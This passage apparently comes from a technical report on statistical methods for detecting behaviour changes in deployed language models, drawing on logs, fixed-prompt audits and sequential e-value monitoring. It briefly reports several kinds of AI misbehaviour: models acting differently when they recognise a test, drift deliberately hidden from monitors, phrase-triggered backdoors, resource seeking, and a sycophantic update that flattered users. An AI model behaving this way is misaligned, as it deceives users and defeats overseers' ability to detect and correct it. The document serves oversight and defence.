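Kireyev weighted refused conversations in real logs to compare them with answered ones. After weighting, the 375 refused conversations with Claude-1 had an effective sample size of only 79, while the 178 with GPT-4.1-mini on general traffic had one of 152. Prompts from two consecutive weeks of one product probably overlap more than refused and answered prompts do, but a new customer or template can greatly reduce the overlap.

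Reweighting can't correct for a prompt that appears only in the second week, because there are no first-week replies to weight. Suppose a template launched at the start of the second week produces 4,000 of that week's 20,000 replies. The operator can still test for a change using the other 16,000, but would have to run the first week's model again to find out how it would have handled the new template.

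A common safeguard is to drop prompts whose estimated e(x) is below 0.1 or above 0.9, but the estimate then applies only to the prompts that remain. When Kireyev trimmed his Claude-1 data this way, the estimated effect of a refusal on whether users continued shrank from −25.1 to −12.6 percentage points. An operator who trims should therefore report how much traffic the result covers.

### Matching near-identical prompts

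Matching relies less on a statistical model. The operator pairs each first-week prompt with a nearly identical second-week prompt and counts the pairs in which the model refused only one of the two. If b pairs have a refusal only in the second week and c only in the first, then

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

when the pairs are independent. Pairs with two refusals or none don't affect the result.

With the refusal rates in the two-category example, this test needs about 13,200 pairs to match the 0.224-point standard error of the raw comparison. If only 4,000 prompts have a partner, the standard error is about 0.41 points, and the test would usually miss a true rise of 0.6 points.

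Close matches can be scarce. In three of Kireyev's samples, there were between 11% and 37% as many close pairs as refused conversations. He searched for partners across the whole collection period, and most of the pairs he found came from the same month, whereas an operator needs pairs that span two weeks.

Users who repeat a request until the model answers it create a further bias. Suppose someone gets a refusal on Sunday and sends the same prompt again on Monday. The Sunday reply is in the pair only because it was a refusal, while the Monday reply can be a refusal or an answer. Such pairs make refusals appear to have fallen even if the model is the same. Requiring the two prompts to come from different users avoids this, but when Kireyev did so, the number of pairs fell by roughly half and the matches were less close.

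### Context-aware MMD tests

The test by Cobb and Van Looveren doesn't require fixed categories or pairs. Its null hypothesis is that, for every context in the new window, scores have the same distribution as they had in that context before. With the prompt's embedding as the context, the test works roughly as follows:

1. For each prompt in the second week, estimate the distribution of scores that similar prompts received in each week.
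2. Compute MMD² between the two estimates and average it over the second week's prompts.
3. Train a classifier to estimate e(x), as in reweighting.
4. Relabel every reply at random, assigning it to the second week with probability e(x), and recompute the statistic. Repeat many times to get a p-value.

An ordinary permutation test gives every prompt the same chance of falling in either week, so the artificial weeks have the same mix. Step 4 keeps the real difference in mix. In the two-category example, sensitive prompts remain more common in the artificial second weeks, so the change in traffic alone doesn't make the real statistic stand out.

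For refusals with the kernel k(x, y) = xy, the quantity that the test estimates is

Σₓ q₂(x) · [p₂(x) − p₁(x)]²

where p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the refusal rates for prompt type x. It is zero in the two-category example. Because the differences are squared, a rise on some prompts can't cancel a fall on others, as it can in a stratified average. The test can therefore detect a model that has become stricter about locks and more lenient about medicine.

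Whether the p-value is valid depends on the classifier in step 3. If the classifier can tell the two weeks apart almost perfectly, e(x) is close to 0 or 1 for every prompt. The relabelling then reproduces the original weeks nearly every time, and the p-value is close to 1 whether or not the model changed. An operator could easily mistake a high p-value caused by this lack of overlap for evidence that the model is stable, so the distribution of e(x) needs checking first.

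The test has no single effective sample size. For a template with 100 replies in each week, the comparison depends mainly on those 200 replies and on replies to any similar prompts, however large the log is.

Step 4 also splits sessions between the weeks, so it has the same problem as ordinary shuffling. The operator could relabel whole sessions instead, with probabilities that depend on the opening prompt. Cobb and Van Looveren's argument assumes independent observations, so it would apply to this version only if sessions are independent and the classifier works at the level of sessions.

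### Changes that operators confirmed

Some reported changes were real. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a condensed version of Anthropic's own report, describes three infrastructure faults that affected its Claude models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Tibo's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes an investigation prompted by complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026.

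| Product and period | What changed | Traffic affected | What missed it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Aug–Sept 2025 | A router sent requests to servers meant for longer inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% at the peak | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics | User reports |
| Claude, Aug–Sept 2025 | Two faults in how servers chose the next token | Some requests to several models, for days or weeks | The same | User reports |
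| GPT-4o, Apr 2025 | New training, partly on users' ratings | ChatGPT's GPT-4o traffic, for about three days | Offline evaluations, A/B tests | Early usage and user feedback |
| Codex, autumn 2025 | Weaker results on older hardware, more summarizing of long sessions, a sampling bug | Under 0.25% of sessions for the sampling bug | Staff use, main product metrics | User reports, then targeted tests |
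| Claude Code, Mar–Apr 2026 | Less reasoning by default, lost reasoning history, an instruction to be brief | Different parts of the traffic at different times | Staff use, initial evaluations | User reports |

These accounts cover only changes that operators found and chose to explain. Outsiders who resend fixed prompts have found others, including the dozens of unexplained shifts reported in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

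User reports revealed most of these changes, but slowly and ambiguously. Claude's routing fault began on August 5, 2025, but complaints didn't rise sharply until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the complaints to that change, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that might have explained them. In 2026, Anthropic again had trouble distinguishing early complaints from normal variation in feedback. Complaints also depend on each other, since people who read that a model has become worse may look for signs of it.

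### Faults that persist within sessions

The routing errors were clustered, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later messages were likely to go there too. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the 16% figure applies to the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, but the share of messages misrouted could be much smaller. If routing errors were independent and affected only 0.8% of messages, someone who sent 45 messages would still have a 30% chance of at least one.

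Refusals caused by a persistent fault can look like ordinary clustering within sessions. In the running example, about 25 sessions in which a faulty server refused all five requests would account for the 120 extra refusals. The session-based test, with a z of 1.81, would miss this fault because persistent users can produce similar sessions. The naive test would detect it, but that test also raises too many false alarms.

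Recording which server produced each reply would help much more than a better standard error. Suppose 0.8% of replies come from the wrong servers and 25% of those are faulty, against 5% elsewhere. The overall rate of faulty replies rises by 0.16 points, which is less than one standard error. But the operator can compare the 160 misrouted replies with the other 19,840 from the same week. This gives a z of about 11, or nearly 8 with a design effect of 2.2. The comparison is valid only if both groups of servers receive similar prompts or the operator adjusts for the differences.

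OpenAI's Codex team used this approach, linking user feedback to the hardware that had served each conversation and modelling how user retention varied with hardware, software version, time of day and other factors. The team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and removed them.

From March 26, 2026, one of the Claude Code bugs made the software discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for over an hour, instead of only once. Each affected session therefore had a normal part and a faulty part. An operator could compare replies before and after the idle period and check whether the difference was larger than in earlier weeks. But many logging systems start a new session after a period of inactivity, which would separate the two parts. Resampling whole users would keep them together.

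### Choosing the score and the window

Better standard errors would not have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update before launch. OpenAI had run an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one, so differences in traffic were not the main difficulty. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, and the results suggested that users liked the update. OpenAI had also used the ratings as a training signal for the update. It had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and it launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

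For other faults, a specific score can be more useful than a general one. The Codex sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-answer, and one of the Claude faults put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. In the running example, 0.25% of sessions is ten a week, too few to affect the refusal rate or a KS test on length. But suppose the operator counts English conversations with unexpected scripts and finds two in the first week and 12 in the second. If such conversations are independent and equally likely in either week, the probability of a split at least this uneven is about 0.013.

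The timing of the windows also matters. The GPT-4o update reached all users on Friday, April 25, 2025, and OpenAI began to withdraw it the following Monday. Comparing that calendar week with the one before would have mixed about three affected days with at least four mostly normal ones, so it would have shown less than half of the change. OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong by Sunday, before the week was complete. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a daily or even hourly comparison would have had plenty of data.

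### What counts as the prompt

The Claude Code changes also show that a conditional test can remove the effect an operator is looking for. None of the changes altered the model's weights. The instruction to be brief, which Anthropic introduced on April 16, 2026, limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. One evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. If an operator uses the model's entire input as the context, a new instruction counts as a new context, and the test attributes its effect to the traffic or finds no overlap. If the context is only the user's message, the same test can detect the effect.

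An operator who wants to know whether the product has changed should therefore condition on what users bring to it, such as their messages and language, but not on the product's own instructions, settings and servers. Follow-up messages are harder to handle because they depend on earlier replies. If a new version refuses more often, users send more complaints and rephrased requests, and adjusting for those messages can hide part of the change. Using only the opening message and first reply avoids this problem, but it can reduce the effective sample size by more than half, as can keeping one random reply per session.

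Sometimes the operator can't separate usage from the product. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read, Codex summarizes it and continues from the summary. Tibo reports that a growing share of sessions used this feature, and that performance fell with each additional summary in a session. The decline looks like a change in usage if the operator adjusts for the number of summaries, and like a change in the product otherwise, because the operator had introduced the feature and encouraged people to use it.

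## Tests that send fixed prompts to the model

Much of the difficulty with logs comes from q(x), the mix of prompts, which users control. An operator can instead choose the prompts and send the same ones in both periods, so a change in scores has to come from the model, the software around it or the scorer. Starting a new session for each prompt also removes the dependence within sessions, because no reply becomes context for another.

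*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early comparison of this kind, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the task. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's performance on fixed tasks for months. ChatGPT's score on one reading-comprehension dataset fell from 58% in March to 48% in April, and the scores moved mainly in two steps, which suggested two updates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that neither study reports how small a change it could have detected.

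### Repeated prompts are still clusters

Suppose an operator sends 100 prompts ten times each in both weeks. The model refuses half of the prompts 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. Two replies to the same prompt then have a correlation of 0.64, even though every reply came from a fresh session. The standard error of the difference in refusal rates depends on whether the operator keeps the prompts:

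| Calculation | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| New prompts of the same kinds each week | 5.8 |
| Naive formula for 1,000 independent replies a week | 2.2 |
| Same prompts in both weeks | 1.3 |

The naive formula greatly understates the uncertainty in the first case and overstates it in the last, where the prompt effects cancel as template effects do in a log.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates variance into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise, while pairing by question reduces the data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of models that solve about half the problems needs a difference of 11 percentage points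 for significance at the 5% level. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

If the model hasn't changed, the expected difference is zero on every prompt, so the choice of prompts can't cause a false alarm in a paired test. The choice does affect the estimated size of a real change, because an update may affect some prompts more than others. An estimate of the average change across all similar prompts therefore has an extra variance of Var(δ)/m, where δ is the change on one prompt and m is the number of prompts. Sending each prompt more often doesn't reduce this term.

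Paraphrases of one question also form a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error for related questions, such as several about the same passage. In a paired comparison, the operator calculates this standard error from the differences between the two periods.

Kaplan's test uses 30 questions for each trait, with six paraphrases of each, and resamples whole questions. In six comparisons between fine-tuned models, the design effect from paraphrases ranged from 0.9, in the one comparison without detectable drift, to 3.0, in the one with the most drift. Pairing should produce this pattern, because it removes differences in how the model usually answers each question but not differences in how much its answers changed.

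### Testing a model against itself

With fixed prompts, an operator can sample one model twice and check that the test finds no difference. Kaplan did this for 40 configurations of two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The questions tested whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs, accepts human oversight and refuses harmful requests. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of 40 cases for resource seeking, one for oversight and none for refusal. That makes three false alarms in 120 comparisons, fewer than the six expected by chance.

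The null test leaves out variation between server instances, which matters over weeks. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen model on different instances, its results varied by up to about 3 points. Much of this variation disappeared when he excluded replies that took no position, but an operator should still repeat the baseline on several days and servers before trusting its standard error.

Kaplan then caused drift of known strength. He fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers, keeping everything else the same. The table gives the change in the share of acceptable answers on the resource-seeking questions, compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct answers:

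| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on (points) | Qwen, reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers seemed unchanged with reasoning on, but with reasoning off it gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often. A fixed-prompt test therefore covers only the settings it uses. An operator whose product sometimes shortens or skips reasoning needs to test those settings too.

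The test's sensitivity also depends on how many answers were acceptable at the start. With 30 questions, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 points when nearly all answers were acceptable. When fewer were, the change had to be 6.5 to 11 points for the same chance of detection. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A single total score can hide a change in one trait. In a preliminary run on seven traits, the resource-seeking score fell by about 18 points, but the overall score didn't change detectably.

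### Comparing whole replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models serve the weights that Meta released. The test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel that is zero for replies to different prompts. For two replies to the same prompt, the kernel counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with reduced numerical precision or a hidden watermark. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider). Each audit cost less than $1. An operator can look for changes over time by using earlier replies from the same endpoint as the reference.

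This test needs no correction for repeated prompts. Both samples draw prompts from the same list of 25, and each reply is a separate draw, so the pairs of prompt and reply are exchangeable if the models are the same. But the conclusion applies only to that list. For example, Fireworks AI's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed the test on Wikipedia passages but failed it on programming problems and general instructions.

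A test can also send each prompt to the endpoint only once. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take 100 real user prompts from WildChat and request one reply to each. They also generate 100 replies per prompt from a trusted local copy of the model, then rank the endpoint's reply among them by how unexpected its words are. If the models are the same, the ranks for the 100 prompts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are independent and evenly spread over that range.

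Zhu and colleagues also tried a KS test that pools the scores from all prompts. When they compared a model with the same model on different hardware, this test rejected in at most 0.4% of trials at a nominal level of 5%. This is probably because both samples share the same prompts, so differences between prompts affect them equally and cancel, but the KS threshold still allows for those differences. The test loses power as a result. Against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma model, its power averaged 0.017 across different shares of substituted traffic, compared with 0.392 for the rank test.

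*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) probably has the same problem. It applies KS tests to features such as sentiment and vocabulary, using 2,000 reviews per model that come from 20 prompts, each repeated 100 times. It also combines the features' p-values with Fisher's method, which requires them to be independent, although features of the same text are often correlated.

A test on whole replies can also react to trivial differences. One endpoint in Zhu and colleagues' study left out the space at the start of each reply. This shifted every character by one position, and the MMD test rejected in every trial. After they restored the space, it rejected in 21% of trials.

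### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, reduce the cost by choosing prompts that react to very small changes. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. If the two leading tokens have logits that differ by g, and the others are far behind, the model picks the higher one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

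where T is the temperature, a setting for how random the output is. Suppose the two are tied and an update moves them apart by 0.05. At T = 1, the probability rises from 50% to only 51.2%. At T = 0.01, it rises to 99.3%. Chauvin and colleagues call prompts with such ties border inputs. Their method needs only the first token of each reply:

1. Send many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep five whose first output token varies.
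2. Sample each of the five 50 times to record its usual distribution.
3. At every later check, sample each prompt three times and average the total variation distance from the recorded distributions.

Checking every hour would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. On a benchmark of deliberately altered models, the method had an AUC of 0.90. The closest earlier method that also uses only output text, a variant of Gao and colleagues' test, had an AUC of 0.88 at $67 a year. Here too, adding prompts helped more than adding repeats, and five prompts sampled ten times each did better than one prompt sampled 50 times.

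A single check of one prompt is weak evidence. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies will all agree a quarter of the time even when the model has not changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore looked for shifts that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found eight such shifts among 53 commercial endpoints. One of the eight matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model.

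The method can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, so an alarm may reflect an update that no user would notice. The operator still has to measure refusals or another behaviour score separately. A wider search found no border inputs for about a fifth of its 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids searching for border inputs by using the same natural-language prompts for every endpoint.

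### One stream of prompts for two models

If the old version is still available, an operator can send each new prompt to both versions. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score the two replies and place a bet on the difference. Starting from a wealth of 1, the test multiplies its wealth after each prompt by

1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)

where b is the old model's score and b′ the new one's. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, supplies the function φ. Suppose φ is 0.2 for an answer and −0.2 for a refusal. When only the new model refuses, wealth grows by a factor of 1.4. When only the old one refuses, it shrinks by a factor of 0.6. If the models behave identically, these outcomes are equally likely and the average factor is 1, so wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The test rejects when it does.

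This guarantee holds even if replies to the same prompt are correlated, because only the average difference has to be zero. Dividing each factor by e^ε allows differences up to a chosen tolerance ε. For example, Richter and colleagues set ε to the difference caused by a change in sampling settings.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models in small steps and tested for changes in toxicity. The test usually needed hundreds of prompts to detect a change, and it detected almost 80% of even the slightest alterations to Llama 3 within 2,000 prompts. When a model was compared with itself, the test gave false alarms less than 5% of the time. They warn that the test isn't suited to detecting isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase triggers.

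### Changes that fixed prompts miss

Single prompts can't show how a model behaves after an hour of conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient were much more common in longer conversations.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, come closer to such use by fixing only the opening message and having a second model play the user for 20 turns. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience, and graded each reply for behaviours such as flattery and pushback. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between two tests of ChatGPT-5 run two months apart under the same API name. Turns within a conversation are again dependent, so the intervals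 are calculated from the variation between conversations. Each condition therefore has 14 independent units, although it contains 280 turns.

The same study shows that tests through an API may not represent the product. GPT-4o displayed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 did somewhat better through the API. An operator should send test prompts along the same path as user traffic, with the same instructions and settings.

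Rare faults are easy to miss. If a bug affects 0.25% of requests at random, there is a 53% chance that it affects none of 250 test prompts. Even an extremely sensitive prompt helps little when most requests still reach a healthy server. Suppose that, at the 16% peak of Claude's routing fault, the faulty servers always chose the same one of a border input's two tied tokens. The overall split would have moved only from 50–50 to 58–42, a change too small to detect with three samples. If routing depends on the account or the length of the input, short test prompts from one account may never reach the faulty servers.

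A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures recognition by counting unprompted mentions of being tested and by asking models afterwards whether a transcript came from an evaluation. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions about 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, but answers to the most test-like questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others, which is mildly reassuring about accidental drift. Kaplan did not test a model that deliberately hides its drift, and suggests unpredictable prompts from real use as one defence. Zhu and colleagues use WildChat because such prompts also make it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise an audit and send it to the genuine model.

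### Replaying logged prompts

An operator with a log already has prompts from real use. In prompt replay, it draws a random sample of logged requests, including the earlier exchanges in each session, and sends them to the old and new versions. This combines the wide coverage of a log with the controlled comparison of a fixed-prompt test:

| | Log comparison | Fixed prompts | Prompt replay |
|---|---|---|---|
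| Coverage | All recorded use | Only the chosen prompts | A sample of recorded use |
| Cost | Scoring only | From a few tokens per check to thousands of replies | Usually two new replies per prompt |
| Independence | Replies share sessions, users and prompts | Separate draws for each prompt | Separate draws for each prompt |
| Possible causes of a change | Model, product, traffic or scorer | Model, product or scorer | Model, product or scorer |

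If the model hasn't changed, each pair of new replies has an expected difference of zero, whoever wrote the prompt. The replies are separate draws, so an ordinary paired test has the correct false alarm rate even if half the sample comes from one customer, and the operator doesn't need to estimate an effective sample size or choose a block length. Clustering by user or template matters here only when the operator wants to predict the size of a real change in future traffic.

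A replay test can still need many prompts. In the earlier example, 10% of prompts are sensitive. With one reply from each version per prompt, detecting an overall rise of 0.6 points with 80% power takes about 14,400 randomly chosen prompts. By comparison, the session-based test had about 44% power with all 40,000 logged replies. Choosing 35% of the replayed prompts from the sensitive category and weighting the results back to the real mix reduces the number of prompts to about 8,400. If the whole rise comes from sensitive prompts, a test on those alone needs about 1,100.

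Using the logged reply as the old model's answer halves the number of new replies needed, but the operator has to score both replies with the same judge and replay the request through the same product settings. The operator also has to sample rows at random from the whole log, not one row from each session. If refusals make sessions longer, sampling one row per session gives a refused opening message a smaller chance of selection, so the old model appears to have refused less than it did. Generating both replies afresh avoids this problem, but the old version must still be available, for example as a pinned snapshot.

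Replay also keeps the old model's earlier replies in the context of each request, so it can't show whether a new version would gradually steer conversations in a different direction. Requests that depend on live information or take actions, such as searching today's news or sending an email, need a recorded or simulated environment. Otherwise the two versions may be tested under different conditions, or the same email may be sent twice.

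## Monitoring a log continuously

Each test so far compares two periods once. Many operators instead run a new test every day, often on several scores, and investigate whenever a p-value falls below 0.05. This routine produces many false alarms even if each test is valid.

### Repeated tests

Suppose a daily test has a false alarm rate of exactly 5%, and its results are independent from day to day. The operator has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days and can expect about 18 in a year. Testing 20 scores every day gives one false alarm a day on average, whether or not the scores are related. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the operator could use a Bonferroni correction, dividing 5% by the year's 7,300 tests. Each test would then need a z of about 4.5 instead of 1.96 to raise an alarm.

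Correcting for clusters doesn't solve this problem. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, simulated surveys in which each respondent made several choices and the tested effect was zero. They clustered the standard errors by respondent, which is valid for a single test, and repeated the test after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. About 35% of the simulated surveys gave a false positive at some point. The rate would have been higher with fresh data for each test, because successive tests on accumulating data usually give the same result.

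Software for monitoring models can have the same fault. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) ran seven detectors from the Python library River at their default settings on 2,500 observations without drift. Four of the seven raised a false alarm in at least 90% of 10,000 runs.

Searching for the date of a change is another form of repeated testing. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, calibrated several tests for a change at the midpoint of 120 independent observations. Applying the same thresholds to the largest result over 73 possible dates raised the false alarm rate from about 5% to between 30% and 51%. Recalibrating for the whole search corrected the rate for independent data. On an autocorrelated series, however, a permutation test of the whole search that shuffled single observations gave false alarms 49% of the time. Shuffling blocks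 of 20 reduced the rate to 4.5%, but the test then detected only 22% of real changes.

### Ever raising an alarm, or raising one rarely

An operator can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts, or set a minimum for the average time until a false alarm (the average run length). Independent daily tests with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 have an average run length of 1,000 days, but they have a 31% chance of raising a false alarm within a year and are certain to raise one eventually.

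A long average run length is a weak guarantee on its own. A rule that raises an alarm on the first day half the time, and otherwise waits 2,000 days, has an average run length of about 1,000 days. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, therefore also requires that the probability of a false alarm in the first n days be at most n divided by the target run length. With a target of 1,000 days, this allows at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on the first day, which excludes the rule above.

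Bounding the probability of ever raising a false alarm makes sense if an alarm triggers something disruptive, such as withdrawing a model. A team that investigates each alarm and then restarts the monitor can probably accept a bound on the average run length (the mean time to a false alarm) instead, which allows faster detection of changes that happen long after monitoring starts.

### Wealth as evidence

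*Hypothesis testing with e-values*, a 2024 book, motivates e-processes with the problem of looking at a p-value repeatedly. The usual way to build an e-process is to bet that something has changed, as Richter and colleagues do in their audit of paired replies. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each observation multiplies that wealth by a nonnegative factor. The bettor chooses each bet before seeing the observation, and if nothing has changed, the expected factor given everything seen so far must be at most 1.

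For refusals with a known baseline of 5%, the factor can be

e = 1 + λ(X − 0.05)

where X is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and λ is the size of the bet. A λ of 0.126 suits a rise to 5.6%. Each refusal then multiplies the wealth by 1.12 and each answer by about 0.994. At the baseline rate, the expected factor is 0.05 × 1.12 + 0.95 × 0.994, or 1.

The alarm threshold comes from Ville's inequality, which has a short derivation:

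1. The operator stops when the wealth first reaches 1/α, or on day n if it hasn't reached 1/α by then.
2. No stopping rule of this kind can make a fair game profitable, so the expected wealth at that moment is at most 1.
3. The wealth is at least 1/α if there was an alarm and never below zero otherwise, so its expected value is at least (1/α) × P(alarm by day n).
4. Therefore P(alarm by day n) is at most α. Since this is true for every n, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is also at most α.

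At α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If the refusal rate rises to 5.6% when betting begins, and replies are independent, log wealth grows by about 0.000365 per reply. The wealth then reaches 20 after about 8,200 replies, or just under three days.

The method has worked well in at least one realistic test. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeatedly gave an AI judge the same set of human-rated answers to check whether the judge had changed. When it hadn't, an e-process with a 10% limit on false alarms raised one in 3% of simulated streams. A z-test on a rolling window, repeated at every new score, raised one in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

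### Unknown change times

A bettor who starts before the model changes loses money until it does. With λ at 0.126, the bettor's wealth falls by a factor of about 1,150 in an average week without a change. After ten such weeks, the bettor would need about ten weeks of changed replies to recover and reach a wealth of 20.

The solution is to start a new bettor every day and add up their wealth. Farran gives the bettor who starts at step s an initial stake of 1/(s(s + 1)). These stakes add up to 1 over an unlimited period, so the combined game is still fair and the threshold of 20 still applies. The operator only has to update one number. If eₜ is the product of all the factors on day t, and wₜ is the new stake, the total is

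Mₜ = eₜ (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

This makes the test less sensitive to late changes. A bettor who starts on day 100 has a stake of only 1/10,100 and must multiply it by 202,000 to reach the threshold alone. Saha and Ramdas (2026) show in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that, with suitable stakes, the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the change time.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo introduced a different approach in *E-detectors* (2022). In its simplest form, every new bettor receives a full unit:

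Dₜ = eₜ (Dₜ₋₁ + 1)

By day t the bettors have received t units, so if nothing has changed, the expected value of D when the operator stops is at most the expected number of days until then. An alarm at D = A therefore takes at least A days on average. If the operator stops within m days, the probability of a false alarm by then is at most m/A, by the same argument. With A = 1,000, the bound for a month is 3%. The e-detector satisfies both Ramdas's extra condition and the one on the average.

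*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) proves that every alarm rule with a slightly stronger version of this guarantee is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold. An operator who considers only e-detectors therefore doesn't miss any better rule of that kind, but still has to find good bets.

An operator monitoring several scores can run a detector for each and raise the threshold. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if the average run length is finite, an alarm still eventually comes when nothing has changed, and every score reported then is a false discovery. They therefore limit errors relative to the expected monitoring time. With 20 scores and a threshold of 20,000 for each, the expected number of false reports is at most 0.001 per expected day of monitoring, whatever rule the operator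 uses to decide when to stop.

The table shows roughly how long each method would take to detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.6% that begins on day 100, if replies were independent:

| Guarantee | Growth needed | Days to detect |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, change date known | 20 | 3 |
| The same, change date unknown | 202,000 | 12 |
| Average run length of at least 1,000 days | 1,000 | 7 |
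| The same rate of false reports across 20 scores | 20,000 | 9 |

These times assume that the operator knows the baseline exactly. Saha and Ramdas remove this assumption by computing a detector for every possible constant rate and raising an alarm only when the smallest detector value crosses the threshold. Their results on detection delay require a long stable period before the change.

### Unfair bets inside a session

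Ville's inequality allows dependent observations as long as each bet is fair given the past. For reply lengths, the spread of the next score can depend on earlier scores as long as its expected value does not. For a yes/no score, the probability of a yes determines the whole distribution, so if the chance of a refusal is 5% after every possible past, the scores are independent. A bet against a constant 5% is therefore unfair whenever refusals cluster.

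In this example, each session has five replies, which are all refusals in 5% of sessions and all answers in the rest. The bet on the first reply is fair, but that reply determines the other four. After a refusal, the bettor is certain to gain 12% on each of them, and after an answer, to lose about 0.6% on each. A whole session therefore multiplies wealth by 1.12⁵, or 1.76, with probability 5%, and by 0.969 with probability 95%. The expected factor is 1.0085, so wealth grows by 0.85% per session on average even when nothing has changed.

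The effect on false alarms is much larger than that gain suggests. After each session, the bettor's wealth is the fifth power of what it would be if they had bet only on first replies, which is a fair game. The wealth therefore reaches 20 as soon as the fair wealth reaches 1.82, the fifth root of 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most 1/1.82, or 55%. It is also at least 49%, because the fair wealth can't overshoot 1.82 by more than a factor of 1.12. So the false alarm rate is about one half, when it was supposed to be at most 5%.

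For small bets, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is roughly α^(1/D), where D is the design effect. With a within-session correlation of 0.3 and D = 2.2, this probability is about 26%.

### One bet per session

The bettor can make the game fair by splitting the stake into five equal parts, betting one part on each reply, and not reinvesting until the session ends. The factor for the session is then the average of the five factors:

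e = 1 + λ(Y − 0.05)

where Y is the share of replies in the session that were refusals. An average of factors that each have expected value 1 also has expected value 1, however correlated they are. If all five replies agree, the session multiplies the wealth by 1.12 or 0.994, as a single reply would. With a session correlation of 0.3, the best bets make every time in the table about 2.2 times longer, so the e-detector would take about 15 days instead of seven.

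Sessions overlap, so the operator should fix each bet when its session opens and settle bets in the order the sessions opened. Otherwise bets on short sessions settle first, and short sessions may have different refusal rates from long ones. The baseline must also be the share of refusals in each session, averaged over sessions, which differs from the rate per reply if refusals make sessions longer.

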